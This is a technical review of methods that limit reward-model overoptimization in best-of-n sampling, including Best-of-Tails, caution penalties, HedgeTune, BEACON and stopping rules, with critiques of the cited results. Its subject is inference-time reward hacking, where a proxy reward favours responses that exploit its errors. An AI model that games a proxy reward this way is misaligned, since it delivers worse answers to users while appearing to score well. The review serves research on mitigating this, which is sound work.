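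| Error in the simulator | Hard best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 1/16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 1/8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 1/2 |

Without any selection, the share was 43.8%. Soft selection therefore nearly doubled the benefit under the first error and more than doubled it under the second. But each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, and these results use the best of the four values of λ that the researchers tried. The best λ for one error type was eight times the best λ for the other. Very soft selection, with λ at twice the spread, lost most of the gain.

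### Best-of-Tails: a different rule for each prompt

Soft best-of-n weights responses by an exponential of the score. The chi-squared rule weights them linearly, which limits the influence of an extreme score. In Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues move between the two according to how a prompt's top scores are distributed. They first scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then:

1. Draw and score n responses, and take the K highest scores, with K about √n.
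2. Compute κ, the average over those K scores s of log[(1 − t)/(1 − s)], where t is the next score below them.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant chosen in advance.
4. Pick a response at random, with weights [1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

When α is close to 1, the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-n, and when α is 2, they are linear. The Hill estimator gives a large κ in the heavy-tailed case, when the top scores crowd toward the maximum, so selection favors high scores less strongly. When high scores are rare, κ is small and the weights stay close to exponential, because linear weights would seldom select a high score.

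Suppose K is 4, κ₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. If the five highest scores on one prompt are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then κ is 0.81, α is 1.62, and the top response has 2.5 times the weight of the fifth. If the five highest scores on another prompt are 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, then κ is 0.05, α is 1.09, and the top response has 2.2 times the weight of the fifth, although its lead is a tenth as large. With the same λ, soft best-of-n would give the top response e⁴⁰ times the weight of the fifth on the first prompt and 55 times on the second.

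The method adds very little computation, since it only sorts existing scores. Hsu and colleagues' tests used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues. The tasks were grade-school math, competition math, and college math and chemistry. They drew 4,096 responses per question and tested n up to 1,024. Ordinary and soft best-of-n often gained accuracy at first and lost it at large n, so a λ that is too small doesn't prevent overoptimization. The chi-squared rule avoided the loss but stopped improving early.

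Best-of-Tails did better than all of these in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with the 2-billion-parameter reward model on competition math. In the others, it roughly matched whichever fixed rule suited the task. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote the answers and a separate reward model supplied r*.

The chi-squared rule may work better than it did in these tests. Huang and colleagues' algorithm recalculates a cutoff for each prompt and rejects every response that scores below it. Hsu and colleagues write the rule without a cutoff and make the weights proportional to 1 + r/λ, so a response that scores 1 can have at most twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. If they tested it in that form, it was bound to stop improving early.

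Best-of-Tails selects mildly on a typical prompt. The researchers set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, so the median prompt has an α of 1.5. If its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.01, the average selected score is about 0.75 at any large n, the same as for best-of-3. The method selects strongly on prompts with a much smaller κ.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for α is a heuristic and that κ is noisy when n is below about 50. Scores that form several clusters can make κ misleading. The method also needs a maximum score, but reward models trained on comparisons have no natural maximum. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect soft best-of-n, but it can change κ and the weights in Best-of-Tails.

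### Penalizing answers unlike the others

Another approach still selects the highest-scoring response, but first subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues did this in 2024 with regularized best-of-n, a precursor of the later methods. Hsu and colleagues describe one form of it as a penalty on the Wasserstein distance from the reference policy, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a single response, this is its average distance to the reference policy's responses, estimated from the other draws. A response unlike the others therefore needs a much higher proxy reward to be selected.

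The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of n, reaching 130,816 for 512 responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block consider comparing every pair impractical even at moderate n. Whether it is impractical depends on how the system measures distance. If it first turns each response into a vector, comparing all the pairs takes much less computation than generating the 512 responses, but running a language model on each pair would be very slow.

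The penalty also treats all oddity alike. An answer can be unusual because it exploits the reward model or because it is unusually good.

### Caution: asking what the reward model finds familiar

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity from inside the reward model. Their method, caution, reverses an idea from reinforcement learning in which an agent seeks out situations it can't predict. They train a small network, the predictor, to guess the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses from the language model. The predictor should do well on familiar kinds of response and badly on strange ones. The new score is

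r(x, y) − w · d(x, y),

where d is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features and w is the weight of the penalty. Best-of-n then returns the response with the highest new score.

Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels. At selection time, each response needs two extra passes, one through the predictor and one through the early layers of the reward model. Together they take about as much compute as scoring the response once more, so the total extra compute grows in proportion to n.

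The main tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and OASST, the weakest of the four reward models in the earlier experiments. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then also tried it on harder math (MATH-500) and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. These were the accuracies at each method's best n and at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
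|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512, but by only 3.3 points when each method used its best n. Most of the benefit at large n therefore comes from protection against a bad choice of n. Yu and colleagues describe the accuracy as rising steadily with n, but their figures include a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The penalized score is also a proxy, so hard selection can overoptimize it too.

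On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best. A method that always prefers familiar responses can do well simply because using the reward model's scores makes selection worse, as it clearly did on BigBench-Hard. These results support the penalty as a warning signal, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work alongside a good reward model.

On a question about loads of laundry, the reward model scored a long, step-by-step solution highest among 1,000 responses, though its answer and format were both wrong. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which matters in a test with automatic grading and might matter less for essays or advice.

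Two checks support the choice of features. When the predictor had to match a random network's features, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. More elaborate predictors matched the reward model's features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections. They had apparently learned to predict the features of strange responses too, which made them worse at detecting those responses.

Yu and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting with linear rewards, that caution's advantage over best-of-n in true reward grows at least in proportion to √(log n). The theorem relies on strong conditions on the features and the predictor. Yu and colleagues criticize the chi-squared rule as too conservative because it restrains all unusual responses, including those the reward model judges correctly. Block, a coauthor of the paper, helped develop that rule.

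### What replaces n, and is it easier to set?

With caution, the operator still has to choose n, though a poor choice does less harm. Best-of-512 moves the policy by up to 5.2 nats with or without the penalty, but the penalty changes the direction of the move. The operator also has to choose a weight w, where 0 means only the reward model and 1 means only the penalty. On GSM8K, any w from 0.6 to 1 gave an accuracy of about 80% or more at n = 512. On the other two tasks, the penalty alone beat the mixture, so a weight chosen on one kind of prompt may not suit another. A new reward model also requires a new predictor.

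In soft best-of-n, λ replaces n as the limit on optimization once n is large, and n can then be chosen based on compute alone. But unlike n, λ depends on the units of the score. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so switching reward models can change the strength of selection without anyone noticing. Selection is also stronger on prompts whose scores are widely spread. Khattar and colleagues dealt with the dependence on units by dividing the scores by their typical spread. Replacing the scores with ranks solves both problems, but 1/λ then acts much like n.

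Best-of-Tails replaces a single n with a strength that varies by prompt, but it requires three settings. Unusually, its κ₀ can be set without knowing the true reward, because the median κ is computed from proxy scores alone. This isn't possible for λ, which Best-of-Tails also uses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with soft best-of-n at an optimized λ, and with Best-of-Poisson, a variant with a random number of draws. Finding the best λ requires some estimate of r*, which an operator could instead use to choose n directly.

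## 2025 to 2026: rules for choosing n

Researchers who use best-of-n usually pick a round number and apply it to every prompt. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 8, 16 and 32 as standard settings. By the usual formula, these values move the policy by at most 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5 nats, about as far as the values that Nakano and colleagues chose for WebGPT based on compute. The standard settings are conventions that don't account for the reward model, even though in tests by Huang and colleagues, n = 8,192 was far too high for one reward model and worked well with another.

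Earlier work offered two better-founded ways to choose n, but both need information that an operator rarely has. Fitting the curve of Gao and colleagues takes gold scores at many values of n. The theoretical balance between too few samples and too much error depends on the reward model's error and the reference policy's coverage. The rules from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what the operator must know:

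| What the operator must know | What the rule does | Protection against overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| The true quality of a set of responses | Finds the n at which true reward peaks | Direct |
| The price of one more response | Stops when the expected rise in score is worth less than the price | None |
| The scores alone, on problems with right and wrong answers | Estimates when wrong answers will start to win | Partial |
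| The number of comparisons used to train the reward model | Gives the rate at which n can grow with the data | Indirect |

### Labels of true quality

If people have labeled a set of responses with their true reward, finding the best n for those prompts is a matter of calculation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* again replaces each response with its rank u among the reference policy's draws. Write r*(u) for the average true reward of responses at rank u. The winner's rank has density n · u^(n−1), so the average true reward of best-of-n is

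f(n) = ∫₀¹ r*(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues use an example in which r*(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). True reward is near zero for low-ranked responses, rises to 1 at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward, f(n), is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

Their main theorem states that f(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. As n grows, quality could therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking". According to the paper, the slopes of r*(u) at the lowest and highest ranks determine which pattern occurs. Quality should rise and then fall if r* increases with rank at the bottom and decreases at the top.

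The theorem is too broad as stated, because average quality can rise, fall and rise again as n grows. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 80th percentiles of learned reward and for the top 0.1%, and zero for all others. Average quality then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 2, falls to 0.03 at n = 25 and climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Average quality has at most one peak if the true reward at rank u, r*(u), rises up to some rank and falls beyond it, which is the usual picture of overoptimization.

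The condition on slopes also fails. In the paper's example, r*(u) is flat at the lowest ranks, so under the condition quality should decline immediately, but it more than triples before falling. Whether quality rises or falls at first depends on the whole curve, because going from one response to two changes average quality by twice the covariance between r* and rank. Best-of-2 therefore helps whenever higher-ranked responses tend to be better.

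The method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, works as follows for best-of-n:

1. Collect responses and give each one a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace the proxy rewards with ranks between 0 and 1.
3. Find the n at which ∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The expression in step 3 has the same sign as the slope of f(n). A slightly larger n shifts probability from responses below rank e^(−1/n) to those above it, and at the peak the gain and loss cancel. In the example, the peak is at n = 12.5. The same idea gives the best temperature λ for soft best-of-n with a fixed n. At that temperature, the covariance between the selected response's true reward and its rank within a batch of draws averages zero. Khalaf and colleagues caution that this case is harder because their guarantee doesn't cover it and simple estimates can be numerically unstable.

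For ordinary best-of-n, an operator with the same labels could instead average over subsets of the responses and pick the n at the highest point on the resulting curve, without assuming a single peak. Labels are the main expense in both methods. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, with a language model as judge or a stronger reward model that would be too expensive to run on every query. Like WebGPT's validation model, either one may share the reward model's mistakes, which would make the chosen n too high.

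### A random number of samples

The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. When the reward is the rank, the resulting policy is almost identical to exponential tilting. At the same average rank, its KL exceeds the minimum possible by at most 0.007 nats. Unlike n, μ doesn't have to be a whole number, so an operator can adjust the strength of selection smoothly.

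Best-of-Poisson offers little practical gain because best-of-n is already close to the optimum. Compared with best-of-4, it can reduce KL divergence by at most 0.02 nats at the same average rank, but it needs about 4.7 samples per query. It also draws only one response for some queries, which leaves nothing to select from. Its value is mainly theoretical, as a way to sample from a policy very close to the ideal one without training.

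### What the calibration experiments found

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They then made faulty proxies by reversing the scores at the top of the range, affecting between 5% and 20% of responses. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best temperature had about 10% more expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. The size of this advantage depends on holding n fixed for ordinary best-of-n, since a smaller n would also have avoided much of the damage.

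The other experiment reused the responses that Coste and colleagues collected, 12,600 for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% of labels reversed. They repeated each setting with four random seeds and used a larger reward model for the gold scores. In many runs the gold score rose and then fell as n increased, more clearly with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. In other runs it fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In a few it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n.

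Where there was a peak, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ scored about as high as best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and its score stayed nearly flat as n increased. Tuning λ therefore protected against later increases in n but did not produce better answers than tuning n. Some runs declined and then recovered at large n, so a calibration search that stops at the first decline would miss the recovery. The experiments also find the best value on each curve without testing how well a value found on one set of prompts works on another.

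### The price of another response

Some rules need no labels, only a price for each response. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat sampling as a case of the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A player opens boxes one at a time, pays c for each, and keeps the best prize found. If the boxes are alike and the player knows how the prizes vary, the best strategy uses a threshold τ that satisfies

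average of max(r − τ, 0) = c.

At this threshold, one more box would add exactly its price on average. The player stops at the first prize of at least τ.

Suppose that prizes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A prize exceeds τ with probability e^(−τ), and the average excess is then 1, so the expected gain over τ from opening a box is e^(−τ). Setting this equal to the price c of opening a box gives τ = log(1/c). At a price of 0.01, the threshold is 4.6 and the player opens 100 boxes on average. This is the threshold sampling that Beirami and colleagues analyzed, with the threshold set by the price.

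For a new prompt, the operator doesn't know how the scores will vary. The algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues estimates the upper half of the score distribution from the draws so far. It uses a deliberately high estimate of the threshold τ so that a few misleading draws don't make it stop too early. As the estimate improves, the threshold falls toward its correct value.

Because scores are comparable only within a prompt, the researchers convert them into acceptance rates. The benchmark is an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for the prompt, and a response that scores d points below it has an acceptance rate of 2/(1 + e^d). A response one point below the benchmark has a rate of 54%, and any response above it has a rate of 100%. A variant for operators who can't specify a price stops sampling as soon as a response reaches a chosen acceptance rate.

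The tests used 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, with 960 responses drawn for each combination. To reach the same acceptance rate, the variant with a target needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed n, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When the main algorithm and a fixed n used the same average number of samples, the main algorithm found the higher-scoring response more than 54% of the time in most settings, because it stops early on some prompts and uses the saved samples on others.

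BEACON, a method by Wan and colleagues, is a Bayesian version of the same idea. It assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. It draws three responses, then updates its estimates of the mean and spread after each further draw. It looks up the expected gain from continuing in a precomputed table, and stops when that gain is below the penalty for another draw or when n reaches a maximum. It tends to stop early when the scores are close together or the best one is far above the mean.

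The table compares BEACON with best-of-32, both using a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The math figures are accuracies averaged over three sets of competition problems, and the instruction figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

| Task and language model | One response | Best-of-32 | BEACON | Average samples with BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
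| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Math, Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Instructions, Grok-3-Mini | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

BEACON used 51% to 88% fewer samples and lost between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. Part of the reduction comes from using 32 samples as the baseline, since later samples add little. The comparison by Kalayci and colleagues measures the contribution of adaptive stopping more fairly because it holds the acceptance rate equal. Both methods also add delay, because the system must score each sample before determining whether to draw another. Drawing in small batches reduces this delay.

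### Why a price does not prevent overoptimization

Both stopping rules maximize the proxy reward minus the cost of sampling, so they treat the proxy r as if it were the true reward r*. In the exponential example, halving the price of computation doubles the average number of draws from 100 to 200, but the n at which the true reward peaks doesn't depend on that price. As models become cheaper to run, a rule based on price alone will therefore choose an ever larger n.

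The rules also handle reward model errors badly. When the model overrates a response so much that its score is far above the others, sampling tends to stop and the user receives that response. BEACON replaces extremely low scores with the mean so that they don't distort its estimates, but it does not adjust extremely high scores. The rules also give more samples to prompts whose scores vary widely, even if much of the variation is error.

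Stopping early can still avoid some overoptimization by accident. With a second, smaller reward model, BEACON raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's math accuracy to 32.0%, while best-of-32 reached 31.0% with twice as many samples, though a one-point difference could easily be chance. The method of Kalayci and colleagues gives no extra value to scores above the 99th percentile, which also limits the search. But they chose that percentile to match typical values of n, without evidence about true quality.

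An operator can combine the two approaches. BEACON needs a maximum n, which Wan and colleagues set to 32 by convention. The operator could instead use labels to find the n at which the true reward peaks, set that as the maximum, and use the price to decide when to stop earlier.

### The shape of the scores

On problems with right and wrong answers, the scores themselves contain some evidence of where the peak lies. Yano and colleagues use their picture of a contest between the top right answer and the top wrong one to predict how accuracy changes with n. Let p be the share of right answers among the model's responses, and q the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both draws are right, or if one is right and outscores the other, so its accuracy is

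p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

Subtracting the single-draw accuracy p leaves p(1 − p)(2q − 1). The second draw therefore helps exactly when q is above one half. If both score distributions are bell curves, q depends on which mean is higher, and the outcome at large n depends on which spread is larger:

| | Scores of right answers vary more | Scores of wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises toward 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls toward zero |
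| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises toward 100% | Accuracy falls toward zero |

If the spreads are equal, the side with the higher mean wins at large n as well.

The best of n draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Write μc and σc for right answers, and μw and σw for wrong ones. When right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the two maxima meet where

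μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means and spreads of 1 and 1.3, the exponent is 1/0.18, or 5.56, and n* is about 259. The result is very sensitive to the spreads. If the second spread is 1.25, n* is about 2,980, and if it is 1.35, n* is about 59.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for when wrong answers catch up, not as the exact best n. The two can differ greatly. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.3, if half of all responses are right, exact calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 15. It falls to about 64% at n* = 259 and returns to the 50% of a single draw only at about n = 3,000. In the researchers' simulations, n* was close to the observed peak, so how well the formula works depends on the combination of means and spreads.

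### Stopping without labels

The operator doesn't know which answers are right, so the stopping rule estimates this from the scores. Once a prompt has at least 32 responses, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to their scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the system computes n*, stops once it has drawn that many responses, and returns the one with the highest score. The fit takes very little computation, and the operator doesn't need labels or a price.

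The tests used the 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model described earlier. These were the accuracies for four of the six reward models, with up to 8,192 samples. The last three columns cover only the cases in which a larger n made accuracy worse:

| Reward model (parameters) | All cases, fixed n = 8,192 | All cases, stopping rule | Harmed cases, n = 32 | Harmed cases, fixed n = 8,192 | Harmed cases, stopping rule |
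|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (1.7 billion) | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork (4 billion) | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork (8 billion) | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI (8 billion) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule used 21% to 32% fewer samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In the harmed cases it recovered part of the loss, but stopping at n = 32 would have done better. Stopping every case at 32 would have been worse overall. With the largest Skywork model, accuracy across all cases rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192.

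The figures for harmed cases at n = 8,192 need some caution because most samples of that size, drawn from a pool of 10,000 responses, have the same top-scoring response. Accuracy on each problem therefore depends largely on whether that response is right. The researchers also compared their rule with five versions of the method by Kalayci and colleagues, using the same average amount of computation. They found that their rule performed comparably or better, especially with larger budgets.

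The main danger is that the system mislabels the two groups. If wrong answers have the higher mean but right answers vary more, accuracy should fall and later recover, but the system mistakes the wrong answers for the right ones and may stop before the recovery. In the data, wrong answers had the higher mean in 11.1% of cases, but right answers also had the larger spread in only 1.4% of cases. The pattern the rule is designed to detect, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger spread for wrong ones, occurred in 70.8%. Acting only when the two means differ by at least 1 point would cut the risky share to 0.4% and still cover 57.2%.

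The pattern implies that accuracy will eventually fall, but it is a poor guide to when. Despite that 70.8%, accuracy across all cases was still rising at n = 8,192 for these four reward models. The crossover can lie far beyond any n an operator would use. With the average means and variances that Yano and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and one Llama model, the formula gives an n* of about 120 on grade-school math and about 25,000 on the harder MATH problems.

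Bell curves also only roughly approximate real scores. On one set of MATH responses, that reward model's scores for wrong answers passed a standard test of fit to a bell curve in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 41% for a skewed bell curve. The crossover depends on the extreme upper tail, where a small error in the assumed shape changes n* by a large factor. The rule doesn't apply to essays or advice, which have no clear division into right and wrong.

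### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the effect of training data on the peak. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K the KL budget in nats. The best achievable gain in true reward is then roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)).

While K is below log M, the gain grows with the square root of the KL, as it does at first in Gao and colleagues' curves. Beyond that point, the data limits the gain, so increasing K doesn't raise it further.

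Counting the responses in the data gives an upper limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses are possible answers to a given prompt, the data provides information about at most 2pM of them on average. In the model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the best of m such draws averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The gain therefore can't exceed about σ√(2 log(2pM)), however large K is. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2K).

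To show that a gain of this order is possible, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes just under M comparisons and gives a complete ranking of those responses. A policy can then choose the best of the roughly p√(2M) that suit the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so the two limits on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the law.

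These limits determine the usable n. For n above a few dozen, the KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1. Setting this equal to log(pM) makes n proportional to M, and setting it equal to log(p√M) makes n proportional to √M. So n can grow as a power of M with an exponent between 1/2 and 1, which means four times as many comparisons would justify two to four times as many samples.

The law can't replace calibration because the absolute value of n depends on unknown constants such as p, but it can help update an earlier calibration. If the best n, measured with labels, was 64 for a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, the estimate for one trained on 40,000 comparisons of the same kind would be between 128 and 256.

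### How well the law fits

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. The researchers estimated the gold score at many values of n by averaging over subsets of these responses, then recorded the highest average for each M.

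For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage. The evidence strongly supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but is much weaker on whether the formula should include the square root.

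Best-of-n and exponential tilting, which the researchers approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, followed the same law with nearly identical fits.

The tests support the rule for n less firmly than the law for the gain. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurred. Their largest n was 8,192, so they could not have seen a peak beyond that. They also increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts, in which case extra comparisons on the same prompts would justify a smaller increase in n.

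The theory also doesn't predict the fall in true reward. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. With such a proxy, an excessive KL budget doesn't help, but it also doesn't reduce the true reward as it can with a real reward model. Some of the runs by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward fell from the start, are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more data permits a larger n. They suggest that larger training sets may expose a proxy's errors at smaller values of n. Their proxies had only 44 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest one tested by Aouad and colleagues, and may have been too small to benefit from the extra data.
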